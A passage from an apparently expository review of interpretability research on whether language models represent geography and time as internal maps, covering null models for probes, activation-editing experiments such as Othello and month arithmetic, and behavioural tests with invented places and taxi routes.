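The delays make PCA find a second component shaped like the rate of change of the first, and further terms in the expansion add more components. Without the delays, there would be only one. In real recordings from a memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision looked much like the first and second derivatives of the leading one, so they probably don't represent additional aspects of the decision.

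In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a general control for findings about populations of neurons. They generate random data that match the real recordings in their averages and covariances across times, neurons and experimental conditions, then check whether the structure is stronger in the recordings. Researchers who compare brain maps similarly generate surrogate maps in which neighbouring areas are as similar as in the real map, for example by projecting the cortex onto a sphere and rotating the map randomly.

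Rotation would not work as a null for a geographic probe. If the target is a point on a globe, the rotated coordinates are weighted sums of the original ones, so a linear probe can read them just as easily. Shifting every date by 50 years fails for the same reason, because the probe only has to add 50. A null model for coordinates needs targets or similarities that are smooth but not simply the coordinates in another form.

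### Comparing activations with a distance-only map

To build one such null for a language model, a researcher would subtract the average activation, measure the similarity between the activations for every pair of places, and fit a curve $k(d)$ to how similarity falls with distance. Applying the curve to the real distances gives a table $K_{ij} = k(d_{ij})$ in which similarity depends only on distance. The principal components of this table show what isolation by distance alone would produce for those places, including any distortion from uneven sampling or the shapes of the continents. The researcher could then measure how much of the model's leading components the table reproduces, and examine the pairs of places whose measured similarity differs from the table.

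Earlier work has done parts of this analysis. Karkada and colleagues compared US states with a distance-only table, but judged the match by looking at the maps. Storan and colleagues measured the share of variation in similarity that distance could explain, for months and for stars. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses spatial autocorrelation to show that a model's internal features for place names form geographic patterns. This establishes that neighbours are alike, which the distance-only null already assumes.

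The way similarity falls with distance can help distinguish a stored coordinate from local associations. Suppose a model stores position on a flat map along two straight directions. The squared distance between two activations, after subtracting whatever is unrelated to location, is then proportional to the squared distance between the places. Towns 10,000 km apart have 100 times the squared activation distance of towns 1,000 km apart. Suppose instead that similarity falls exponentially, by a factor of $e$ every 2,000 km. The squared activation distance between places $d$ km apart is then $2(1 - e^{-d/2000})$, which is 0.79 at 1,000 km and 1.99 at 10,000 km, a ratio of only 2.5. This levelling off bends lines into horseshoes. Karkada and colleagues describe the maps in language models as curved sheets, so the real ratio is probably well below 100, though measuring it would be better than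 inferring it from the shape.

A mismatch with the distance-only table would not by itself support an internal map either. If towns in the same country were more alike than their distance predicts, the errors would point to country membership. Errors that followed railways or old trade routes might arise because people often mention the places along them together.

### Asking a probe for arbitrary smooth functions

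Another null keeps the activations as they are and changes the target. The researcher invents a quantity that varies smoothly across the Earth but has no meaning, and trains a probe to predict it. One way to generate such quantities is to draw random values $f_i$ for all the places at once, with

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between two places and $\ell$ controls how smooth the result is. If a probe can read hundreds of these functions as well as it reads latitude, the finding is that neighbouring places have similar activations. Latitude would have no special status in the network. No published study appears to have run this test on a language model, so it is still a proposal.

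The closest precedent is what Harris calls the pseudosession method. It applies to experiments where the researcher generates one of the signals at random, such as the order of rewards. The researcher generates many more sequences in the same way, refits the decoder to each, and checks whether the real sequence is easier to predict than the generated ones. In the simulations, this gave the correct false positive rate. That rate is guaranteed only if the real sequence came from the same random process as the others. Latitude didn't come from a random process, so for a geographic probe the comparison is informative but doesn't give a true significance level.

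A timeline shows what the test could reveal. Suppose that historical figures are spread evenly over a period, and consider two models from which a probe recovers the date with an R² of 0.90. One stores the date along a single direction, with some noise. The other has no such direction, but people from neighbouring dates have similar activations, with a similarity that falls by a factor of $e$ over a quarter of the period. Its activations are made up of waves, and if wave $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, a probe can recover that wave with an R² of $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + s^2)$. These are the approximate scores for the date and for three waves:

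| Target | Date stored along one direction | Neighbouring dates alike |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half a wave (high at the start, low at the end) | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| A full wave (high at both ends, low in the middle) | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| One and a half waves | 0.01 | 0.69 |

A probe for the full wave can distinguish the two models, but a date probe cannot. We can already guess the outcome for years written as numbers, because the curves that Karkada and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B contain faster waves. No one has published the comparison for people's names.

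The second column also shows how to misread the test. In the model where neighbouring dates are merely alike, the date still scores higher than the full wave because it varies more slowly. Similarly, someone who compared latitude with rougher functions would find that latitude scores higher and might conclude that the model stores it. Matching smoothness exactly doesn't help much, since functions as smooth as latitude are mostly mixtures of latitude and longitude. It would be better to test functions over a range of smoothness, plot how the score falls as they get rougher, and see whether latitude lies above the curve.

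High scores on random smooth functions would count against a stored coordinate, but they would not show whether the network uses a smooth arrangement or a set of categories. A network with a separate feature for every country or century could also roughly reproduce most smooth functions by giving each group its average value. High scores would not rule out an internal map either, because a network could compute distances and directions from a curved arrangement in which every place has its own position.

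### The globe probe

The same reasoning applies to a well-known variation on Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment. In October 2024 jacob_drori, in the post *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), replaced latitude and longitude with a place's three coordinates on a globe:

$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\text{lat}\,\cos\text{lon},\; \cos\text{lat}\,\sin\text{lon},\; \sin\text{lat}).$$

The post describes Gurnee and Tegmark's work on Llama-2, but the new probe used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model. It took activations 70 percent of the way through the network and predicted the positions of held-out landmarks with an average straight-line error (through the Earth) of 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin.

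Like the globe that Konkol and colleagues used for word vectors, this target has no break at the date line. The error is probably lower than it would be for the full dataset, because jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks whose country the model couldn't name. For the remaining landmarks, country membership alone would give a good estimate of location.

The post reports no null model, and a reader commented that simple associations between the names of nearby places would probably give a similar result. The theory that Storan and colleagues applied to the night sky supports that suspicion. Under that theory, isolation by distance would produce a globe, because $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the three slowest-varying components and therefore the easiest for a probe to read.

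A researcher could test whether the model stores only those three coordinates of position by also probing for the five next smoothest functions on a sphere, which are $xy$, $yz$, $xz$, $x^2 - y^2$ and $3z^2 - 1$. Towns are unevenly spread over the Earth, so the researcher would first have to subtract from each function the part that a weighted sum of $x$, $y$ and $z$ can predict. A linear probe would then score about zero on all five if the model stored only the coordinates, but only somewhat lower than it does on the coordinates if neighbouring places merely had similar activations. Most of the models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested on the night sky had further components roughly like these five functions, so their activations contain more than three coordinates for each star.

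## Testing whether the model uses the recovered map

All of these checks examine activations but don't test how the model uses them. A network can contain a well-ordered structure without using it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the months arranged in a circle inside GPT-2, then gave it 144 questions such as which month comes four months after January. It got 10 right, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from guessing months at random. Llama 3 8B, which also arranges the months in a circle, got 143 right.

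### Reading a direction and using it

A linear probe can find a direction that no later layer uses. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues on this point.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) separates two questions about whether a system uses a structure. The first is whether later processing responds to the structure at all. The hues of brain cells, for example, might happen to line up with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. The second is whether the system succeeds because the structure matches the world. Williams warns that a language model might instead succeed because its activations match the statistics of text. Those statistics partly mirror the world, so the activations would too, but only as a side effect.

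Researchers test for use by changing activations. Write $h$ for an activation and $u$ for a direction of length 1. Removing the direction gives

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u,$$

and moving the activation along it gives

$$h' = h + \alpha u,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the distance. If the answers get worse after a removal, the network needed something that lay along $u$, but that need not have been a coordinate. Removing a feature for being in France would also spoil answers about where Lyon is. One removal may also leave the same information in other directions. Chen and colleagues describe a remedy from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who train a probe, project out what it finds, and repeat. Moving an activation is usually more informative than removing part of it, because the account under test then predicts a particular new answer.

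A probe's weights can be the wrong direction in which to push an activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first is a town's latitude plus its fame and the second is its fame. The probe recovers latitude by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The activation for an equally famous town one degree further north differs by (1, 0). But pushing along the probe's weights until its output rises by one degree adds (0.5, −0.5), which also lowers the town's fame. If the model's answer then changes, the change in fame could be the cause.

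### What moving a city should change

If a model computes its answers from a map, a single edit should change many answers together, and by the right amounts. Moving Denver's activation 25 degrees east should make the model answer as if Denver were just south of Pittsburgh. Moving it half as far should put it in northern Missouri.

| Question | Denver | 12.5° further east | 25° further east |
|---|---|---|---|
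| Distance to New York | 2,620 km | 1,570 km | 520 km |
| Distance to Salt Lake City | 600 km | 1,650 km | 2,700 km |
| Direction of St Louis | east | south-east | west |
| Local time when it is noon in New York | 10 am | 11 am | noon |

The direction may instead only promote words associated with a region. Moving Denver's representation along it would then make *Pennsylvania* and *Eastern Time* more likely, and perhaps also shorter distances to New York, because these appear together in text. Some of the right changes would therefore occur without a map. The two explanations differ more clearly when the representation is moved halfway. Word associations would then be more likely to give a mixture of Colorado and Pennsylvania than an answer about Missouri. Each published experiment tests only a small part of this pattern.

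### Neurons that track place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Each neuron in Llama-2 computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a fixed curve and multiplies the result by the other. The product sets how much of a fixed vector, the neuron's output weights, is added back to the activation. These neurons were not trained to predict coordinates, but some track location or date fairly well across all the types of name in a dataset. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

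To test this neuron, Gurnee and Tegmark used prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, trying a range of values, and compared it with nine other neurons from the same layer. Changing the time neuron's value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tested, a song, a film and a book.

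The neuron therefore influences dates, but the digit was the only output they examined, and a neuron that favours some digits over others would give the same result. A timeline should also affect answers that contain no date, such as whether a song first came out on vinyl or as a download. The experiment on written years is stronger in this respect because it shifted verb tense, which depends on the date.

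Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the model's loss on the next token rose most:

| Neuron | The ten contexts | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Space neuron, layer 20 | All about climate, seven of them ending just before a climate code such as *Aw* | 2.11 |
| Another space neuron, layer 20 | Five continue with *Europe*, two with *Western* or *Southern* | 1.97 |
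| Time neuron, layer 18 | Nine continue with a song or album title, mostly from the early 1990s | 2.25 |
| Time neuron from the decade test, layer 19 | Six continue with a song or album title, two with part of a date | 1.08 |

A rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. The neuron that affects *Europe* behaves just as a region-word neuron would. The climate neuron could represent something like latitude, but most of its contexts mention the tropics, so it could also be responding to tropical vocabulary.

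Most of the tokens the time neurons affect are titles, so these neurons are harder to explain as promoters of dates. If a model represents that a single came out in 1992, it can narrow down which album the single belongs to, but a neuron for that period's pop music would help in the same way. The lists also cover only the most extreme cases and include no randomly chosen neurons for comparison, and the ten worst contexts for almost any neuron might share a theme.

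### Pushing cities towards other places

Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities in 100 countries from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). They then edited a city's activation in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the probe's error.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, and edited an earlier layer. For GPT-Neo, the classifier's accuracy rose steadily as the edits brought the probe's reading closer to the city's true location. Accuracy fell when the edits went in the opposite direction, and random noise made no difference. They also edited the layer to move the probe's reading for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell,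 but not by enough to change its answer.

The random control shows that random disturbances don't have this effect. But an edit towards the true location adds the right answer to the activation, so we would expect a classifier further along to do better. The classifier is also separate from the language model, so its accuracy shows what information reaches the last layer, not how the model uses it. In the Tokyo example, a direction that promotes South American words would raise Argentina and Brazil together, just as a map would.

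The other experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and Chen and colleagues edited the model's representation of the last token of the name in layer 12. After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy rose by 0.0018, or about two more correct answers in a thousand, and this gain was consistent over 100 repetitions. After 80 steps in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so extra spatial information could hardly help, while removing it greatly reduced accuracy.

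The difference could also come from the procedure. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant factor. If each step changes the error by 5 percent, 80 steps towards the target shrink it to $0.95^{80}$, or about 2 percent, of its original size, while 80 steps away multiply it by $1.05^{80}$, or about 50. Moving away would therefore push the activation far beyond that of any real city, and a network may fail on such an input whatever the direction means. Pushing the activation equally far in a random direction would show whether this is the reason, but Chen and colleagues describe a random control only for the country classifier.

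*Linear Spatial World Models* used invented scenes instead of real places. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects relative to each other, then adds its directions to the activation of the final token to change the model's answer. Each relation had 100 trials:

| Intended relation | Successes out of 100 |
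|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate of 74.3 percent averages over a difference between directions. If the model used a single front-to-back axis, pushing either way along it should work about equally well. The successes are also weak evidence for a map, because a direction that only promotes the word *above* could change an answer to "above" just as reliably. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could add the direction and then ask a question that requires inference, such as which of three objects is highest.

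### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known successful intervention was on a model trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of squares. The network never received a board or the rules, but after training only 0.01 percent of its top predictions were illegal, compared with 93 percent before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent for a network whose training games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

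A small neural network used as a probe identified the state of the squares from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 boards that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that could not.

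Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding one vector to the activation at each layer. The table gives the average number of wrong or missing moves per position, measured against the altered board:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that could arise | 2.68 | 0.12 |
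| Li and colleagues, boards that could not arise | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are much harder than the geographic ones to explain by associations. The colour of one disc affects lines in up to eight directions, so an edit makes some moves legal and others illegal, and the rules determine which. A direction that always promoted the same moves would not produce these results, because the moves that depend on a disc differ from game to game. The network also could not have memorised which moves go with the impossible boards, because no game can produce them.

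Nanda and colleagues could use such a simple edit because they had found a better description of the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares never exceeded about 75 percent accuracy, but one for *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6 percent. Garg's baselines support the same conclusion. Information about which squares have discs is enough to explain the linear score for black and white, while the score for *mine* and *yours* closes 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Latitude and longitude might likewise be the wrong coordinates for a language model's map, so pushing activations along them could fail even if the model uses a map in some other form.

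Nanda and colleagues later found evidence that the network does not always work out legal moves from the board. If it did, it should have the board right in an earlier layer than the moves, but from about the middle of the game, it increasingly often had the moves right first. They suggest that a nearly full board allows shortcuts, because most empty squares are then likely to be legal. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

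*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that networks trained on random games recover more of the game's structure than networks trained on real games. This matters for geography because people's writing about places is far less varied than random play. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) retrained Othello networks on small amounts of data for new tasks, examined how they generalised, and found that even networks that made legal moves nearly 100 percent of the time did not rely on the board. The network's representation of the board still counts as an internal model because the network uses it to choose moves, but it may serve only that purpose.

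These criticisms limit what can be claimed about how the network uses the board, but they don't overturn the intervention results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several other language models on the game and also supports the original claim. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as the network updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. No intervention on a model's representations of real places has yet produced evidence nearly as strong.

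### Adding months without going round the circle

Questions about months allow a similarly precise test for time, since each has one right answer. Engels and colleagues replaced a month's position on the circle with another month's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle of weekdays in Mistral and found that the answer depended on the position's angle.

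The circle therefore carries enough information for the later layers to identify the month or day in the question. Twelve unrelated labels could also identify the month. The model may go further and use the order of the circle to find the answer by rotation, for example by starting at August and moving six places round to February.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses ordinary addition instead. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

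Feucht and colleagues first searched for small sets of directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They checked each set by copying its values from one prompt to another. At the last token of the question, swapping the starting month worked over 95 percent of the time just before the second half of layer 18. Immediately afterwards, that success rate fell by about 80 percentage points and swapping the answer began to work, so the model had evidently combined the two inputs there. But a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

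They then copied the answer directions between months questions and plain sums. Copying from "6+8=" into any months question should make the model answer *February*, and this worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly. Copying from the August question into a sum should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month.

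This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, since a direction that only promoted *February* would also have produced *February* in the sum. It also rules out rotation at this step, because 3 and 15 are the same point on a circle of 12 months, but the copied activations gave different numbers for them. Even for questions the model got wrong, 63 percent of the copies produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the model could add but had trouble converting large sums back into months.

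Circles do appear in the calculation, but they have the wrong sizes for a calendar. The model represents a sum $n$ by its position on several circles at once,

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),\qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.$$

The circle with $T = 10$ records the last digit, and the circle with $T = 2$ records whether the number is odd or even. None of the circles has a period of 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about months. The edits worked only at ten times the natural size, which suggests that these features do not fully control the answer.

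Just 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in layer 18, do most of the adding. Zeroing them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86 percent. The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

The two sets of results are compatible because Engels and colleagues edited the month's token, where the circle identifies the month, while Feucht and colleagues studied the end of the question, where the addition happens. A calendar circle would make the calculation easy, but Llama-3.1-8B seems to calculate in another way. Similarly, a model could arrange cities in a map and still work out distances or time zones without using the map.

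### Moving along a curved surface

Most of these interventions push activations in a straight line, which may not suit a curved map. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with moving activations along a curve. The researchers took activations from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged them for each answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

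Moving an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, the answer tended to jump from Monday to Thursday, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Across the four tasks, the outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs on the straight path as on the curved one.

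Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry shapes behaviour. The orderly sequence is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they fitted the curve through the average for each day in calendar order. Even if the model represented the days as seven unrelated labels, a curve drawn in that order would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday between Monday and Thursday, and a straight line from Monday to Thursday would miss them. Layer 28 also comes well after the addition, so the curve describes how the model represents the answer rather than how it computes it.

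The experiment closest to a map used a five-by-five grid with an arbitrary word assigned to each square. The prompt was a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring squares. With enough of this text, the model's activations formed a sheet resembling the grid, and the model predicted words from neighbouring squares. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, while moving along the other did the reverse. The arrangement of the words was new, so associations learned in training can't explain these results, but associations within the prompt can, because words from neighbouring squares follow each other there.

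As with the days, the fitted sheet passes through the average activation for every square. A stronger test would leave some squares out of the fit, then move an activation to where a missing square should be. If the model produced the right word, the position on the sheet would be at least partly responsible. A researcher could run the same test on Denver by fitting a surface to the activations of American cities outside Missouri, moving Denver's activation along it to where Missouri should be, and asking the model for the time, the distance to New York and the direction of St Louis.

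## Cases where a map and word associations predict different answers

Researchers can also look for a map by asking the model questions, but most questions about places can't distinguish a map from word associations, because places near each other are usually strongly associated too. If a model answers that Lyon is nearer to Marseille than to Oslo, it may be using their positions, or it may be using the fact that Lyon and Marseille share a country and a language and appear together in thousands of sentences. The useful questions are about exceptions, such as nearby places that are rarely mentioned together.

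### Finding the exceptions

Static vectors can't answer questions, and Barenholtz leaves behavioural findings outside the scope of the static baseline, but the vectors could help researchers choose questions for a language model. For each place A, a researcher would look for two other places, B and C, where B is nearer to A but C has the more similar entity vector. When asked which is nearer to A, a model with an accurate map should usually pick B, while a model that relies on associations like those in the vectors should pick C and score well below 50 percent.

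If the model gives distances instead, a regression can separate the two influences:

$$\hat d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{ij} + \beta_2(1 - s_{ij}) + \beta_3 b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\hat d_{ij}$ is the model's answer for the distance between places $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the true distance, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of their entity vectors, and $b_{ij}$ is 1 if a border separates them and 0 otherwise. For a model with an accurate map, $\beta_1$ should be close to 1, and $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ should be close to 0. If associations influence the answers, $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ should be positive. No published study appears to have run either test.

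Four kinds of place are likely to supply exceptions:

| Kind of place | Question | Answer from a map | Answer from associations | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to a distant country | How far is Marseille from Saint-Denis in Réunion, and from Port Louis in Mauritius? | Two distances within 230 km of each other | Saint-Denis is much nearer, because Réunion is part of France | Memorised distances |
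| Neighbours across a language border | Is Strasbourg nearer to Stuttgart or to Paris? | Stuttgart (about 110 km, against 400 km) | Paris | Frequent mentions that Strasbourg is on the border |
| A new place described in the prompt | Velmar is 150 km south of Bergen. Is it north or south of Oslo? | South | North, like Bergen | Written calculation from remembered coordinates |
| Places never mentioned together | How far apart are these two small towns? | Roughly the true distance | A typical distance between their regions | Country knowledge, if the towns are in distant countries |

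The two islands in the first question are about 230 km apart, so no city can be nearer to one than to the other by more than that. Velmar is an invented name, and a model that simply treats it like Bergen will give the wrong answer, because Bergen is slightly north of Oslo.

### Names and borders that mislead

*GPSBench* includes a question about which town in a list is far from the others. Some models took *Rye* to mean the town in England, when the list meant Rye in Australia, and so picked the wrong outlier. A model using a map would also misplace Rye if it had identified the wrong town, so this error isn't evidence that the models relied on word associations instead. A fair test with places that share a name would first check that the model has identified the right one, for example by asking for its country.

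Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked three models for the direction from one city to another. In seven of their 14 questions, the states, countries or continents of the two cities suggested the wrong answer. Toronto, for example, is slightly south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada is mostly north of the United States. They asked each question ten times:

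| Model | Misleading questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33% correct | 86% correct |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 86% |
| Llama-2-70B | 7% | 89% |

Llama-2-70B gave Gurnee and Tegmark their most accurate world map. That map might still be too imprecise to distinguish the two degrees of latitude between Portland and Toronto, but then the errors should go both ways, leaving the model right about half the time. A score of 7 percent suggests that the larger region consistently biases the answers. The evidence is limited, because there were only seven misleading questions and accuracy tended to be lower for pairs of cities almost due east–west or north–south of each other. The models usually got the main direction right, for example that Toronto is east of Portland.

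GPT-4 gave the wrong direction for Portland and Toronto even when it had printed the correct coordinates of both. Newer models may not make this mistake. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 percent in *GPSBench* on calculating both distances and directions from given coordinates. A model that can recall two cities' coordinates and do the trigonometry will answer contrast questions correctly regardless of how its activations arrange the cities. Tests of current models should therefore ask for an immediate answer without written reasoning.

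Mistakes about direction can come from poor reasoning rather than a faulty map. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 models on template questions about compass directions in described scenarios, and even the reasoning models could not reliably answer all of them. These failures show trouble with reasoning about directions, but they are little evidence of whether a model knows where places are.

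Nobody seems to have systematically tested neighbours across a language border, or overseas territories against their nearest neighbours.

### Places learned only from distances

It is hard to know which facts about real places a model has read, but invented places avoid this problem. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* uses 1,024 invented places in a 100 by 100 km region. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on sentences giving the distance and compass direction between pairs of places, then asked it about pairs they had left out. The model's distances were wrong by an average of 0.11 percent after training on 80 percent of the pairs, and by 2.63 percent after training on 40 percent.

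Associations between names can't explain this result. The researchers chose the training pairs without regard to distance, so how often two names appeared together carried no information about how far apart they were. Memorised distances would not help with new pairs. A map is a very efficient way to answer, because 2,048 coordinates are enough to work out the distances for about 524,000 pairs. Still, even the smaller training set gave about 400 distances for each place, far more than ordinary text does for a small town. The experiment shows that a language model can build a map from text, but not that it does so when trained on ordinary text.

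The same researchers then trained the model on shortest routes along the region's roads. It found the exact shortest route for 84 percent of pairs of places it had not seen connected, and a non-linear probe recovered the positions of places with an average error of 3.5 km. But when the researchers changed one step of a correct route to follow a different road, the next road the model chose was passable only 12 percent of the time, and its routes ended an average of 27 km from the destination. The model had learned the positions of places much better than the roads between them.

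*Connecting the Dots* (2024) replaced the names of five real cities, including Paris and Lagos, with invented ones. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions from these cities to known cities at least 2,000 km away, then asked it for each hidden city's real name, country and local food. The model's estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. It was less accurate for cities within 2,000 km, which the researchers attribute to its difficulty in producing distances shorter than any in its training data.

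With this design, a model could use memorised distances instead of working out a position. Text on the internet lists the distances from Paris to many cities, so the model could identify the unnamed place by matching the numbers. Placing the unnamed points in empty countryside would prevent this. In tests on withheld districts, a model could reuse the description of the nearest place it has seen, so Chu and colleagues compared their models' descriptions with ones retrieved from the nearest training location.

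### Adding new places to an existing map

A model with a single map should be able to add a new town to it and then answer every kind of question about that town. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this on small transformers. The training data were answers to seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. Each city appeared only as a code number, and the models never received coordinates. In a model trained on all seven kinds, the leading principal components of the activations formed a recognisable world map.

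Park then added Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and trained the model further on one kind of question about them. After training on angle questions, the model could also answer the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after training on distance questions, it could answer only those.

The activations showed a similar difference when Park trained models on two kinds of question at once. When one kind was about distances, a probe fitted to ordinary cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as when neither was. A model that had learned about Atlantis from the start placed the Atlantis cities as well as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the error. A network can therefore have a map and correctly answer some questions about a new city without putting the city on the map.

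The quality of the map can also vary between models that predict their training data about equally well. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on data of this kind, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses were all within a 5 percent band. Yang and Park then trained each model to give the angle between two lines joining cities, on questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. When the test questions combined cities from both groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

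In another version, the original training data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. The models formed two separate maps, which was almost inevitable because the data barely constrained how the two fitted together. More surprisingly, further training on statements relating the two groups did not join the maps, and none of the 25 models trained this way scored above the researchers' threshold for chance on the mixed questions. A model did improve on these questions when the researchers instead trained it to copy the activations of a model with a joint map.

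Models may use information in a prompt differently from information in their training data. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts relating three people or things, for example that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out the unstated relationship, even when the names were random strings of letters. By combining activations from different prompts, Qin and colleagues found that the models mainly stored each stated link separately and combined the links when a question required it. They did not find that the models placed everyone in a single coordinate system in advance.

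Their tasks covered family trees, orderings, interactions and equivalence, but not places. If models handle places the same way, a model could answer the question about Velmar by combining the new fact with what it knows about Bergen. It would still need to know roughly how far north of Oslo Bergen is, so a correct answer would be evidence that it stores distances or positions, but not that it had added Velmar to a map. No published study appears to have asked models a broad set of questions about real cities whose locations the prompt has changed.

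### A street map from taxi rides

The best-known test of this kind is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained transformers on taxi rides between intersections in Manhattan. Each ride was recorded as an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-east, with no other information about the streets. The real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links.

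Vafa and colleagues created three training sets. One used the shortest route for each ride, another varied street lengths to imitate traffic before finding the shortest route, and the third used random walks. The models did very well by the usual standards. Their preferred next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

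Predicting a legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has an accurate map, because many wrong maps allow the same turn. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two rides reach the same intersection by different streets and have the same destination, the legal ways to continue are identical, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how well it does this. If two rides are in different situations, some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the distinction score measures the share of these that the model recognises. A perfect map scores 1 on both:

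| Training rides | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

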